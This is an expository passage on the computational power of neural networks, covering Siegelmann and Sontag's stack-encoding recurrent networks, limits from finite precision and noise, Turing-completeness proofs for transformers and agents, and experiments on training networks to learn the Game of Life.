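In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992), each neuron adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function, σ, to the result. This function changes negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged. A neuron can therefore hold a fraction such as 13/16, and the fraction can have any number of digits.

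Siegelmann and Sontag split the tape into two stacks, as Rendell did in Life. If a stack contains the bits b1, b2, b3 and so on, starting from the top, one neuron stores it as the number

q = (2b1 + 1)/4 + (2b2 + 1)/4^2 + (2b3 + 1)/4^3 + …

In base 4, this writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack is the number 0. Every stack operation then needs only sums, fixed multiples and σ:

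| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) |
| Test whether the stack is non-empty | σ(4q) |
| Push the bit b | q/4 + (2b + 1)/4 |
| Pop the top bit | 4q − (2 × top + 1) |

For the stack 1, 0, the number is q = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top, the network computes 4q − 2 = 5/4, which σ clips to 1. Popping that 1 gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which stands for a stack containing a single 0. Pushing the 1 back gives 1/16 + 3/4 = 13/16 again.

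The stack is encoded with the base-4 digits 1 and 3 because ordinary binary digits would put some stacks with different top bits too close together. In binary, a stack holding only a 1 would be 0.1, and a stack with a 0 on top of many 1s would be 0.0111…1. These two numbers can be arbitrarily close, yet the network would have to output 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A fixed network can't do this in a fixed number of steps, since its output changes only gradually with its input. With the digits 1 and 3, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2 if the top bit is 0, and is at least 3/4 if the top bit is 1. No stack has a value between 1/2 and 3/4, where σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1, so σ(4q − 2) equals the top bit.

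When the bit inverter from the first section runs on the input 101, the right stack holds the scanned symbol and everything to its right, and the left stack holds the squares already passed.

| Tape | Left stack | Right stack | Top of right stack | What the network does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** 0 1 | 0 | 55/64 | 1 | pops the right stack, pushes 0 on the left |
| 0 **0** 1 | 1/4 | 7/16 | 0 | pops the right stack, pushes 1 on the left |
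| 0 1 **1** | 13/16 | 3/4 | 1 | pops the right stack, pushes 0 on the left |
| 0 1 0 **B** | 29/64 | 0 | none | halts |

The final 29/64 is 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, so the left stack contains 0, 1, 0 from the top down.

### Following the rule table

The network also has to choose the right operation at each step. It has one neuron for each of the machine's states, and the neuron for the current state has the value 1 while the others have the value 0. Further neurons detect which rule applies by computing the "and" of k bits as σ(b1 + … + bk − k + 1). In the inverter, let s be 1 in the working state, e be 1 if the right stack is non-empty, and t be its top bit. Then σ(s + e + t − 2) is 1 exactly when the machine is reading a 1, and σ(s + e − t − 1) is 1 exactly when it is reading a 0.

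Applying the chosen operation seems to require multiplication. If a control bit c decides whether to pop a stack, the new value should be c times the popped value plus (1 − c) times the old one. Jordan Pollack had designed a universal network in 1987 whose neurons multiplied their inputs, and he conjectured that this was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag refuted the conjecture by using large negative terms to switch off the unwanted value:

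new q = σ(4q − 2 × top + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c).

When q = 13/16 and c = 1, the first part is 1/4 and the second is σ(−3/16) = 0, so the network pops the stack. When c = 0, the first part is σ(−11/4) = 0 and the second is 13/16, so the stack doesn't change.

The weights in this formula are small numbers. According to Siegelmann's *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), the construction needs only fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators from −4 to 8. The weights correspond to a rule table. The tape is stored in the changing values of the neurons, almost entirely in the two that hold the stacks.

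### Size and speed

*Turing computability with neural nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) described an earlier version with fewer than 100,000 neurons. That network encoded the tape in unary, as a count, which made the simulation exponentially slow, like the counter machines in Life. The 1992 network has 1,058 neurons and simulates T steps of a Turing machine in 4T updates, plus a number of updates proportional to the length of the input. Each simulated step takes four updates, one each to read the stacks, detect the rule, compute the possible new stacks and combine them.

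The figure of 1,058 neurons comes from converting Minsky's universal machine, which has seven states and four symbols, into a two-stack machine with binary symbols. The converted machine has a control unit of size 84, so the network needs 12 × 84 + 50 neurons. Siegelmann and Sontag called the estimate very conservative.

Siegelmann reduced the number of neurons to 886 with a two-layer design, then merged the layers so that the network simulates one machine step per update. The merged design needs wider gaps between stack values. For two stacks, it encodes these values in base 40 with the digits 31 and 39, and the upper limit on the number of rule-detecting neurons rises from 758 to about 52,500.

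Most of the neurons in any of these designs could be all-or-nothing. Jiří Šíma proved in *Three Analog Neurons Are Turing Universal* (2018) that a network of all-or-nothing neurons can simulate any Turing machine if it has just three additional neurons with graded values.

The limits from the previous section also apply here. No algorithm can decide, for every network of Siegelmann and Sontag's kind, whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0, or whether the network ever settles into a fixed state. Both questions are decidable for all-or-nothing networks, which must eventually repeat a state. A designer also chooses the weights, and the proof does not show whether training would find them.

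### Ordinary numbers as input

In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, the input arrives one bit at a time, and a few extra neurons push the bits onto a stack. Many networks instead receive an ordinary number, such as the brightness of a pixel. *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2025) extends the simulation to such inputs. Its neurons use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. The older construction can also be built with ReLU neurons, because σ(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

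The difficulty is converting a number between 0 and 1 into a stack of binary digits. The first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, but a network's output can't jump, so any converter must give wrong results for some inputs near such a boundary. Bournez and colleagues run two converters in parallel, one on x and one on x shifted by half a unit in the last place. The two fail on different inputs, so at least one result is right, and an error signal shows which one to use. Converting p binary digits takes p^2 passes through the network, or 400 for 20 digits.

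Bournez and colleagues describe a single network, at most 12 neurons wide, that can approximate any continuous function from d numbers to d numbers in the range from 0 to 1, for a fixed d. The user gives it a description of the function and the desired accuracy as extra inputs, then repeatedly applies the network to its own output. The better-known universal approximation theorem guarantees only that some network exists for each function and accuracy, and it may be a different and much wider network each time. Bournez and colleagues' network is closer to Turing's universal machine because it takes the function as part of its input.

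Running time also carries over. A Turing machine can approximate a function in polynomial time exactly when a network can do so in polynomially many passes. A network only three neurons wide can simulate a Turing machine on input that is already encoded. Bournez and colleagues do not present any of this as a practical way to train networks, and their construction still relies on exact arithmetic.

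### What happens when the digits run out

Each stack symbol takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. Standard double-precision arithmetic keeps 53 significant bits, so one neuron can hold 26 symbols, or 27 if the top one is a 0. Two stacks give the machine a tape of about 52 squares.

Suppose a stack has a 0 at the bottom and 25 more symbols above it, and the network pushes a 1. The new number q needs 54 binary places, and the computer rounds off the last one. This changes q by only 2^−54, so the top symbols still read correctly, but every pop multiplies the error by 4. After 26 pops the error has grown to 1/4, which is exactly the value q should have when only the 0 remains, so the network reads the stack as empty.

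Assuming unlimited memory is more misleading for this network than for a laptop. The network has 1,058 neurons but runs out of tape after about 52 squares, whereas a thousand all-or-nothing neurons can store up to a thousand bits. Adding ordinary neurons doesn't help, because the design keeps the whole tape in the two stack values. A longer tape requires more digits per neuron, at two bits per square. The result is a family of networks with increasing precision rather than one fixed system, a distinction that also matters for transformers.

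If the neurons' values are stored to any fixed number of digits, the network has finitely many states and is a finite automaton. Siegelmann proved that if all the weights are whole numbers and the neurons start at 0, the network can recognise exactly the regular languages, as McCulloch and Pitts's networks can, because σ can then produce only 0 or 1.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

At the other extreme, a weight could be an irrational number, whose digits never end or repeat. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) proved in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* that networks with such weights can compute more than any Turing machine, and that one irrational weight is enough.

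The halting problem gives a simple example. Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let h_n be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it doesn't. Let one weight be the number that encodes the infinite stack h_1, h_2, h_3, …. To find out whether program 5 halts, the network copies the weight into a neuron, pops the stack four times and reads the top bit.

Siegelmann and Sontag's general construction stores circuits instead of single answers. For each input length, some circuit of logic gates gives the right answers to all inputs of that length. The weight's base-9 digits describe all these circuits. For instance, the digits 022242 describe a gate: 0 marks its start, 22 means NOT, and 242 means its input comes from the second of three wires. A network of roughly 1,000 neurons reads the digits until it reaches the circuit for the length of its input, then simulates that circuit.

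Every yes-or-no question about strings of bits has such a family of circuits, so these networks can answer them all. But the circuits may be exponentially large, in which case the network takes exponentially long. In polynomial time, the networks can answer exactly the questions that have polynomial-size circuits, a class called P/poly. This class includes some undecidable problems, such as the halting problem when n is written as a row of n marks, but probably no NP-hard problems.

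Siegelmann and Sontag allowed real weights because physical systems contain constants that nobody can measure exactly. For example, the long-term motion of a mass on a spring depends on the exact stiffness and friction, even if no program could compute their digits.

The dispute is over what the mathematics implies about machines, not the mathematics itself. The logician Martin Davis objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that the networks produce uncomputable answers only because their weights already contain uncomputable information. An encoder that does all the computing raises the same problem. No program can calculate a weight that would let the network solve the halting problem, so nobody could build such a network on purpose. The weight is also unlikely to arise by chance. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, but the digits of a randomly chosen one are almost certain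 to be useless for solving the halting problem.

A second objection is that no experiment could detect the extra power. Siegelmann and Sontag themselves pointed out that over any finite period, rational constants close enough to the real ones produce the same behaviour. To answer for program 5, the network uses only the first five base-4 digits of the weight, and a Turing machine could store those five digits in its rule table. The weight needs infinitely many digits only for the claim that one network handles all inputs.

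Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proved that networks reach the same power if their weights, connections and number of neurons change over time. Their model does not restrict how these changes come about, so the changes may follow an uncomputable sequence. Davis's objection therefore applies here as well.

### Noise

Siegelmann and Sontag claimed that their networks are weakly robust, meaning that small enough errors do not affect a computation. The longer the computation, the smaller the errors must be. An error of one millionth in a stack value grows to about 1 after ten pops, by which time it has destroyed the stack.

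Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998), in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, showed that the problem does not depend on this particular encoding. They studied networks and other analog systems whose values receive a small random disturbance at each step, and required the probability of a right answer to be safely above one half. Under broad conditions, any amount of noise reduces such a system to the power of a finite automaton. Its values lie in a limited range, and noise makes nearby values impossible to tell apart reliably, so the system can distinguish only finitely many states. Noise therefore removes both the extra power of real weights and the Turing completeness of networks with rational weights.

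Gaussian noise limits a network even more because, although usually small, it can occasionally push a neuron to any value in its range. Maass and Sontag (1999) proved that networks with this noise can't even recognise every regular language. They can't reliably report whether a long input began with a 1, because each step has some chance of erasing the memory. Apart from a finite number of exceptions, they can recognise only properties that depend on the last few symbols.

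Gács's cellular automata protect information by spreading it over infinitely many cells, but a network with a fixed number of neurons can't protect its tape this way.

### Counting with limited precision

Practical recurrent networks have limited precision, but they differ in how they use it. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav compared two popular designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018). Both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add.

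In an LSTM, each memory value follows the rule

new value = f × old value + i × candidate,

where f and i are two separate gates and the candidate lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, the network can add 1 or subtract 1 at each step, and the value can grow without a fixed limit. This makes it a counter. A GRU has only one gate for this purpose:

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate.

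A GRU computes each new state value as a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the value stays in that range. To count, a GRU would have to fit every count into that range, and with limited precision it runs out of distinguishable values.

An LSTM can check whether a run of a's is followed by equally many b's by counting up and then down, which no finite automaton can do for all lengths. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on this task with runs of up to 100 letters. The LSTM answered correctly for runs of up to 256, after which its count began to drift. The GRU made errors even on lengths it was trained on, and for runs of more than 38 a's it accepted strings with one b too many.

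Minsky proved that two counters are enough for universality, but this doesn't make an LSTM Turing complete in practice. Weiss and colleagues allowed the network one step per input symbol, whereas a two-counter machine must keep running long after it has read its input. The counters also can't count past 16,777,216 in single-precision arithmetic, because adding 1 to that number gives the same number again. A two-counter machine that stores the number 25 as a power of 2 already needs a counter value of 33,554,432.

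### Memory that grows

A recurrent network whose neurons have limited precision needs a growing number of memory locations to be Turing complete. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Stephen Chung and Hava Siegelmann (2021) added a memory module that recruits new fixed-precision neurons when the network needs more space and releases them when it doesn't. The network keeps only the part of the tape near the head, and the module stores the rest in pieces. If each memory neuron held 26 symbols, a tape of a million squares would take about 38,500 memory neurons.

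Chung and Siegelmann proved that a network of 54 neurons with such modules can simulate a universal Turing machine. The simulation time is proportional to the number of steps simulated and does not depend on how much memory is in use. The neurons act as the rule table, and the modules supply the tape, much as the convoys of rakes do for Rendell's machine in Life.

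## In what sense are transformers Turing complete?

A transformer can simulate every Turing machine if it can write any amount of text before answering, because the text serves as a growing memory. It is not Turing complete if it must answer immediately. Proofs of Turing completeness assume the model can read back as much of its text as the computation needs, and most also assume that its numerical precision increases as the text gets longer. Actual models have a fixed context window and fixed precision, so what they can compute depends on what the surrounding software does with text that no longer fits.

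### One pass and many

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens to each position, and a small network then processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of computation in one pass, whether the text has ten tokens or a million. A recurrent network, by contrast, takes more steps on a longer input.

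According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place single-pass transformers inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. TC⁰ lies within NC, and predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so unless P = NC, no transformer can predict Rule 110 in one pass for every number of steps. Single-pass transformers probably cannot even simulate some finite automata, such as one that keeps track of five cups while someone repeatedly swaps two of them.

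Chain of thought removes this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. The result of one pass becomes part of the input to the next, so a hundred written tokens allow a hundred passes in sequence. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after every swap, so each pass handles only one swap. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses an alternative, the looped transformer, which sends its internal vectors through the same layers again without writing tokens.

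*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it may write. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can run any finite automaton. With a polynomial number of tokens, the kind of transformer in the paper can solve exactly the problems in P, although so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical.

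### A tape made of tokens

In the standard construction, each token records the state the Turing machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves in one step. The model works out the symbol under the head from these tokens, without ever writing out the whole tape.

Suppose the first four tokens record these steps, starting on square 0 (the states are left out):

| Token | Square | Symbol written | Move |
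|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | left |

To produce the fifth token, the model first adds up the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. The sum is 0, so the head is on square 0. Attention then finds the latest token that wrote on this square. Tokens 1 and 3 both did, so it selects token 3, and the scanned symbol is 0. If no token had written there, the model would use the original input at that position, or a blank if the input doesn't reach that far. Finally, the small network in the last layer applies the rule table to the current state and the scanned symbol. The rule table is finite, so a network of fixed size can store it.

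The second step is the hard one. In attention, each position computes a query, and each earlier position supplies a key and a value. Attention returns an average of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the query. Averaging the moves therefore gives h/i instead of their sum, h, where h is the head's position and i is the number of tokens so far. If the head is on square 1 after two tokens and again after four, the fractions are 1/2 and 1/4, which don't match.

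Merrill and Sabharwal solved this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The model forms the vector

(h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i)

and rescales it to length 1, which cancels i. In both cases above, the result is (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2). The product of two such vectors is 1 if the squares are the same and less than 1 otherwise, so tokens that wrote on the right square get the highest score. A further term in the score favours the latest of them.

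The construction needs more precision as the head moves further out. For squares 1,000 and 1,001, the product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1. Each doubling of the distance requires about four more bits to tell neighbouring squares apart, so the number of bits must grow with the logarithm of the computation's length.

### What the proofs assume

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) gave the first proof in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Their transformer has a separate encoder that reads the input, computes with exact fractions of any length, and uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the tokens with the highest score. To keep the computation out of the encoding, they required that a Turing machine be able to calculate the input vectors and the stopping condition in linear time.

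They also proved that the model needs information about the order of the tokens. Without it, the output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. The strings ab and abab would produce the same output, so the model couldn't determine whether the number of a's is even.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs no separate encoder, no positional encodings and only logarithmic precision. It still relies on a form of hard attention, a rule that each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself, and a slightly generalised layer normalisation.

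Practical transformers use softmax attention, which gives every token some share of the weight. In a long text, the small shares given to other tokens can together outweigh the one token that matters. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search for a single token by simulating a counter machine, since attention is good at comparing how often different tokens occur.

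Each written token in their construction names one instruction of the counter machine. A counter's value is its starting value plus all the changes made by the instructions written so far. To test whether a string has an even number of a's, for example, the model repeatedly writes a token S, meaning "subtract 2", until the number of a's minus twice the number of S's is zero. For four a's, it writes S twice and then accepts. For three a's, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects.

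This is enough if the order of the letters doesn't matter. For arbitrary strings, the model also needs a relative positional encoding, which adjusts attention scores according to the positions of the two tokens. The model writes filler tokens until the length of the whole text, in binary, encodes where the first letter of the alphabet occurs in the input, then does the same for every other letter. For an input of only 20 letters, the text must grow to at least 2²¹ tokens, about two million, before the counter machine starts. Jiang and colleagues left the analysis of how many steps their simulation takes for future work. They also multiplied all attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, so that attention can stay focused as the text grows.

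Another line of work reduced the precision to a constant. An earlier construction by Li and Wang treats the text as a queue that contains the whole tape. Simulating each step of the Turing machine requires going through the entire queue, so a tape of s squares takes about s tokens per step. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, December 2025) reduced this to about s^c tokens, where c can be any positive number, however small, if the model has enough layers and attention heads (units that each perform their own attention within a layer).

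The saving comes from splitting each half of the tape among several queues of increasing size. The symbols nearest the tape head are in the smallest queue, and those further away are in larger queues that the machine rarely accesses. If a model has 6,000 attention heads across all its layers and simulates a machine with two tapes, s^c is at most 2 for any tape of up to 2⁵⁰⁰ squares. The number of tokens per step is a constant multiple of s^c.

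In this table, n is the length of the input, t the number of machine steps and s the number of squares used.

| Proof | Attention | Precision | Window | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | exact fractions | n + t | proportional to t |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | hard, with ties averaged | proportional to log(n + t) | n + t | t, plus the output |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax, scaled by log n | exact numbers | all text so far | no bound given |
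| Li and Wang | hard | constant | s + 1 | about t × s^c |

### One system or a family?

In every row of the table, the window grows with the computation. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such proofs therefore do not show that any one deployed transformer is Turing complete. They define a fixed system as a model with fixed weights, precision and window, a fixed rule for choosing the next token, and a fixed context manager, the software that decides which tokens the model sees at each step. Such systems are Turing complete as a class only if, for every computable function, a single system computes it on inputs of every length.

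Cui and colleagues compare a scaling family, whose window or precision grows, to a family of circuits, each of which handles inputs of only one length. If a Turing machine solves a problem in time T(n), then for each n some circuit with on the order of T(n)² gates solves it for inputs of length n, but nobody concludes that a circuit is Turing complete. On their view, results about scaling families show what resources a transformer needs at each input length, which is useful to know but is a different claim from Turing completeness.

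Li and Wang's construction uses constant precision, but it still isn't a single fixed system. Each model's attention looks back by fixed distances that depend on the tape length s, so a longer tape requires a model with different distances and a larger window.

### Summarising old text

What a fixed system can compute depends heavily on its context manager. In one common method, the model summarises the contents of its window when the window is nearly full. The summary replaces those contents, and the system continues with the rest of the input. Cui and colleagues point to the commands for compacting a conversation in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

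A system that only summarises is no more powerful than a finite automaton. Anything it retains from the input it has read must be in the window. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window that holds N of them, the window has about V^N possible contents. The current contents and the next part of the input determine the next contents, so the possible contents are the states of a finite automaton that reads the input once from left to right. Writing more text doesn't help, because the system can still retain only what fits in the window.

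Suppose the system must check whether two strings of bits, separated by a #, are equal. There are 2^m possible first strings of length m. Once 2^m exceeds the number of possible window contents, two different strings, x and x′, must leave the same contents in the window. The system then gives the same answer to x#x and x′#x, so one of its answers is wrong.

This limit can be very high. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the argument guarantees a failure only for strings longer than about 17 million bits, or two megabytes. The theorem rules out any single system that works at every length, but it is little help in predicting the length at which a particular model will start to make mistakes.

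### Appending and Lag systems

Alternatively, the software can store the whole text, including the part that doesn't fit in the window. The model takes the first N tokens as input and outputs one new token, which the software adds to the end of the text. The software then deletes the first token and repeats the process.

The text stays the same length, so this system's memory is limited to a fixed multiple of the input length. Cui and colleagues proved that it can do everything a Turing machine with that much memory can. It is therefore exactly as powerful as a linear bounded automaton, the kind of machine in Pratt's objection to Smith's proof. It can compare two strings of any length, but it is not universal.

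The proof uses an observation from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) that this way of generating text is a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963. Each of a Lag system's rules assigns a word to a particular sequence of N symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the first N symbols of its string, adds that rule's word to the end, and deletes the first symbol. A tag system, by contrast, chooses its word based on one symbol and then deletes several.

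With N = 2, three kinds of rule are enough to move a Turing machine's head to the left. If neither of the first two symbols carries the head's mark, the first goes to the end unchanged. If the second carries the mark, the first goes to the end with a mark added. If the first carries the mark, it goes to the end without it. In this example, bold type shows the mark:

| Step | First two symbols | Symbol added | String afterwards |
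|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | a b **c** d |
| 1 | a b | a | b **c** d a |
| 2 | b **c** | **b** | **c** d a **b** |
| 3 | **c** d | c | d a **b** c |

If the string is read as a closed loop, the letters are still in the order a, b, c, d, but the mark has moved from c to b.

Moving right is much harder. The system rewrites each symbol while looking at the neighbour on its right, so information can travel only to the left. To reach the square on its right, the mark must go almost all the way round the loop and stop at the correct place. Schuurmans and colleagues did this with extra marks that circle at different speeds. With 100 symbols in the loop, simulating a machine step to the left takes 200 steps of the Lag system, and a step to the right takes 980,400.

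The loop also has to grow if the head reaches the end. For this, the system needs rules that delete one symbol and add two, a blank square and a new end marker. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that a Lag system that reads two symbols and adds at most two can simulate any Turing machine. If it can add only one, it can't be universal, however many symbols it reads.

### A universal machine in a prompt

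Schuurmans and colleagues applied this construction to a 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine by Neary and Woods. The resulting Lag system has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, and only 16 of the rules add two symbols. They put the whole rule set into a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and made the model always choose the most probable token. The model gave the right output in all 2,027 cases.

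These tests cover computations of any length because each call contains only the prompt and two symbols, so there are 2,027 different calls. The same reasoning applies to a gate in Life once a builder has tried all its inputs. For the model, this reasoning holds only if it always gives the same output for the same call, even after billions of calls.

The model only looks up one rule at a time, while the software stores the text, moves the window and adds the output. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the three before it, could do the same job. They also conjectured that a language model with random weights is almost certainly universal. Their result still shows that an existing model, with its weights unchanged, can act as the rule table of a universal computer.

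In an earlier paper, from 2023, Schuurmans connected a language model to an external memory that it could read and write. This system is also universal, since the memory can hold a Turing machine's tape. But it used separate programs to interpret the model's output and manage the memory, and Schuurmans and colleagues later described this as a weakness because those programs did some of the computing.

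### Agents with memory and tools

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) denies that a transformer is universal by itself but proves that agents are. An agent here is a loop that calls transformers repeatedly and keeps its results in memory.

Qiao and colleagues' negative results use a different definition from Cui and colleagues'. The transformer has fixed weights but can read the whole text, however long it gets, so the context window doesn't limit it. With fixed precision, it still can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, because in a long enough text, small attention weights round to zero and the numbers that encode positions start to repeat. Qiao and colleagues proved that such a transformer fails on any task where every number of repetitions of some block gives a different answer, as with 1 + 1 + … + 1.

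With exact numbers, the difficulty is that attention spreads out. In a text of n tokens, changing one token other than the last changes the output by at most

C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. This approaches zero as n grows. A single changed digit in a long sum should change the answer, but the model's scores for the possible next tokens hardly move. It therefore can't prefer the right token by a fixed margin on inputs of every length. Without a required margin, Qiao and colleagues proved only that training produces a suitable transformer with probability zero under certain conditions, one of which limits how many different chains of thought are allowed for each input. They left open whether a transformer with exact numbers could be universal if these conditions were dropped.

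This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' proof. In their model, multiplying the attention scores by log n lets one token keep a large share of the attention in a text of any length. The transformers Qiao and colleagues studied don't have this factor.

Qiao and colleagues' agent uses two fixed-precision transformers, which can be a single model with two prompts. One checks whether the computation has finished. If it hasn't, a tool selects the relevant part of the memory, the other transformer applies the Turing machine's rule to it, and another tool writes the result back. This loop runs at most one more time than the number of steps the Turing machine takes. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and each must finish in time proportional to the length of its input.

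These limits on the tools are looser than Cui and colleagues' limits on context managers, which may only add or remove a fixed number of tokens at the ends of the stored text. A tool that runs in linear time could carry out a whole step of a universal Turing machine on the memory, leaving the transformers almost nothing to do. A transformer does apply the rules in Qiao and colleagues' construction, but their definition of an agent doesn't require this.

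In an extreme case from Cui and colleagues, the context manager can run Python programs. The whole system is then Turing complete whatever the model does, because Python is Turing complete given unlimited memory. We therefore learn nothing about the language model from the agent's universality, just as we learned nothing about the sliding automaton's rule from its correct answers when the encoder had done all the computing.

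### Is growing memory a fair assumption?

One can defend the transformer proofs by the same idealisation that lets people call a laptop Turing complete.

This defence works best for systems that keep their text outside the model. The model is then like the laptop's processor, and only the storage has to grow. Schuurmans and colleagues' result is about such a system, where a longer computation needs more stored text but no change to Gemini or its prompt.

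The defence is also somewhat persuasive when the window grows. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the same weights work for every input length, whereas a family of circuits may have different wiring at each length. Their logarithmic precision has a counterpart in ordinary computers, which need one more address bit each time memory doubles. Exact fractions of unlimited length are harder to defend, since a construction could store the whole tape in the digits of one number, as Siegelmann and Sontag's does.

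The comparison is weaker for a trained model. Adding memory to a laptop doesn't change how its processor carries out an instruction, but enlarging a transformer's context window changes the calculation inside it, because attention then covers more tokens, at distances that may never have occurred in training. Someone can choose weights by hand so that this causes no errors, but the theorems do not show that a trained model's weights have that property.

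## Does a network learn the Game of Life if it can represent it?

The universality proofs for recurrent networks and transformers rely on weights chosen by hand. The Game of Life is a simple test of whether training can find such weights, because researchers know the rule and can generate as many examples as they like, and a network with only 25 weights can represent the rule exactly.

### A network with 25 weights

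One number can carry both of the facts that determine a cell's next state:

s = 2 × (live neighbours) + centre,

where the centre is 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one. A live cell with two live neighbours has s = 5. A cell with three live neighbours has s = 6 if it is dead and s = 7 if it is live. Life's rule produces a live cell only in these cases, so the network has to detect whether s is 5, 6 or 7. Three ReLU units can do this by computing

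h = ReLU(ReLU(s − 4) − 2 × ReLU(s − 6)).

| Live neighbours | Centre | s | ReLU(s − 4) | ReLU(s − 6) | h | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | live |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | live |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | live |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 0 | dead |

For smaller values of s, both inner units output 0. For larger values, the second unit outweighs the first, and the outer ReLU turns the negative result into 0.

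Each inner unit is a 3 × 3 filter with nine weights, one each for a cell and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. The network is convolutional, meaning that it applies the same filters at every cell, just as an automaton applies the same rule. Counting constants as weights, the two filters have 20 in total and the unit that combines them has three. A final unit with two weights turns h into an output close to 0 or 1, for example by passing 40h − 20 through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

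### Training the same network

In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) tested whether gradient descent finds a solution like this one. They gave 64 copies of the 25-weight network different random starting weights and trained each on a million random boards of 32 × 32 cells. Three of the 64 networks ended up predicting every cell correctly.

Wider networks did better. With three times as many filters (85 weights in total), more than half of the runs succeeded. Springer and Kenyon connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well because it contains many small subnetworks, one of which is likely to have lucky starting weights. If three copies of the small network were trained separately, at least one would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time, so the wider network's advantage must come from more than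 having three tries. It may also help that its filters can combine in many different ways.

A network made by stacking one copy of the hand-made design for each step can predict several steps ahead. Two steps take 48 weights. In training, no network of the minimum size learned to predict two or more steps. Two-step networks needed four times the minimum width to succeed more than half the time, and networks for three, four or five steps did not reach that success rate even at 24 times the minimum width.

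Success also depended heavily on the starting weights. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a successful run, reversed the sign of one at random and trained again. About one run in five then failed. When they reversed one sign in a finished solution and resumed training, about nine runs in ten failed to recover a correct network, even though 24 of the 25 weights were still right.

The density of live cells on the training boards also mattered. In the main experiment, it varied from board to board. When every board had about 35 per cent live cells, the smallest network's success rate rose to 14 per cent. A density of 35 per cent is close to the one that leaves the most live cells after one step. Springer and Kenyon suggested that such boards contain more of the cases a network must learn to tell apart, while on very sparse or crowded boards it can do well by predicting that almost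 every cell will be dead.

### A better match between network and task

Six years later, Ahmed and Davis (2026) showed in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* that the difficulty came largely from using ReLU as the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. They kept the smallest design and changed only that function.

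Life's rule is a poor fit for ReLU because the cell's next state changes twice as s increases, from dead to live and back to dead. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so the network has to subtract one ReLU from another to get a function that rises and then falls. A single quadratic can do this. For example, (s − 4.5) × (7.5 − s) is positive when s is 5, 6 or 7 and negative for every other whole number.

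| Activation function | Numbers adjusted in training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Sigmoid | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (small fixed slope for negative inputs) | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| Absolute value | 25 | 8 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU that dips below zero) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 25 | 15 of 16 |
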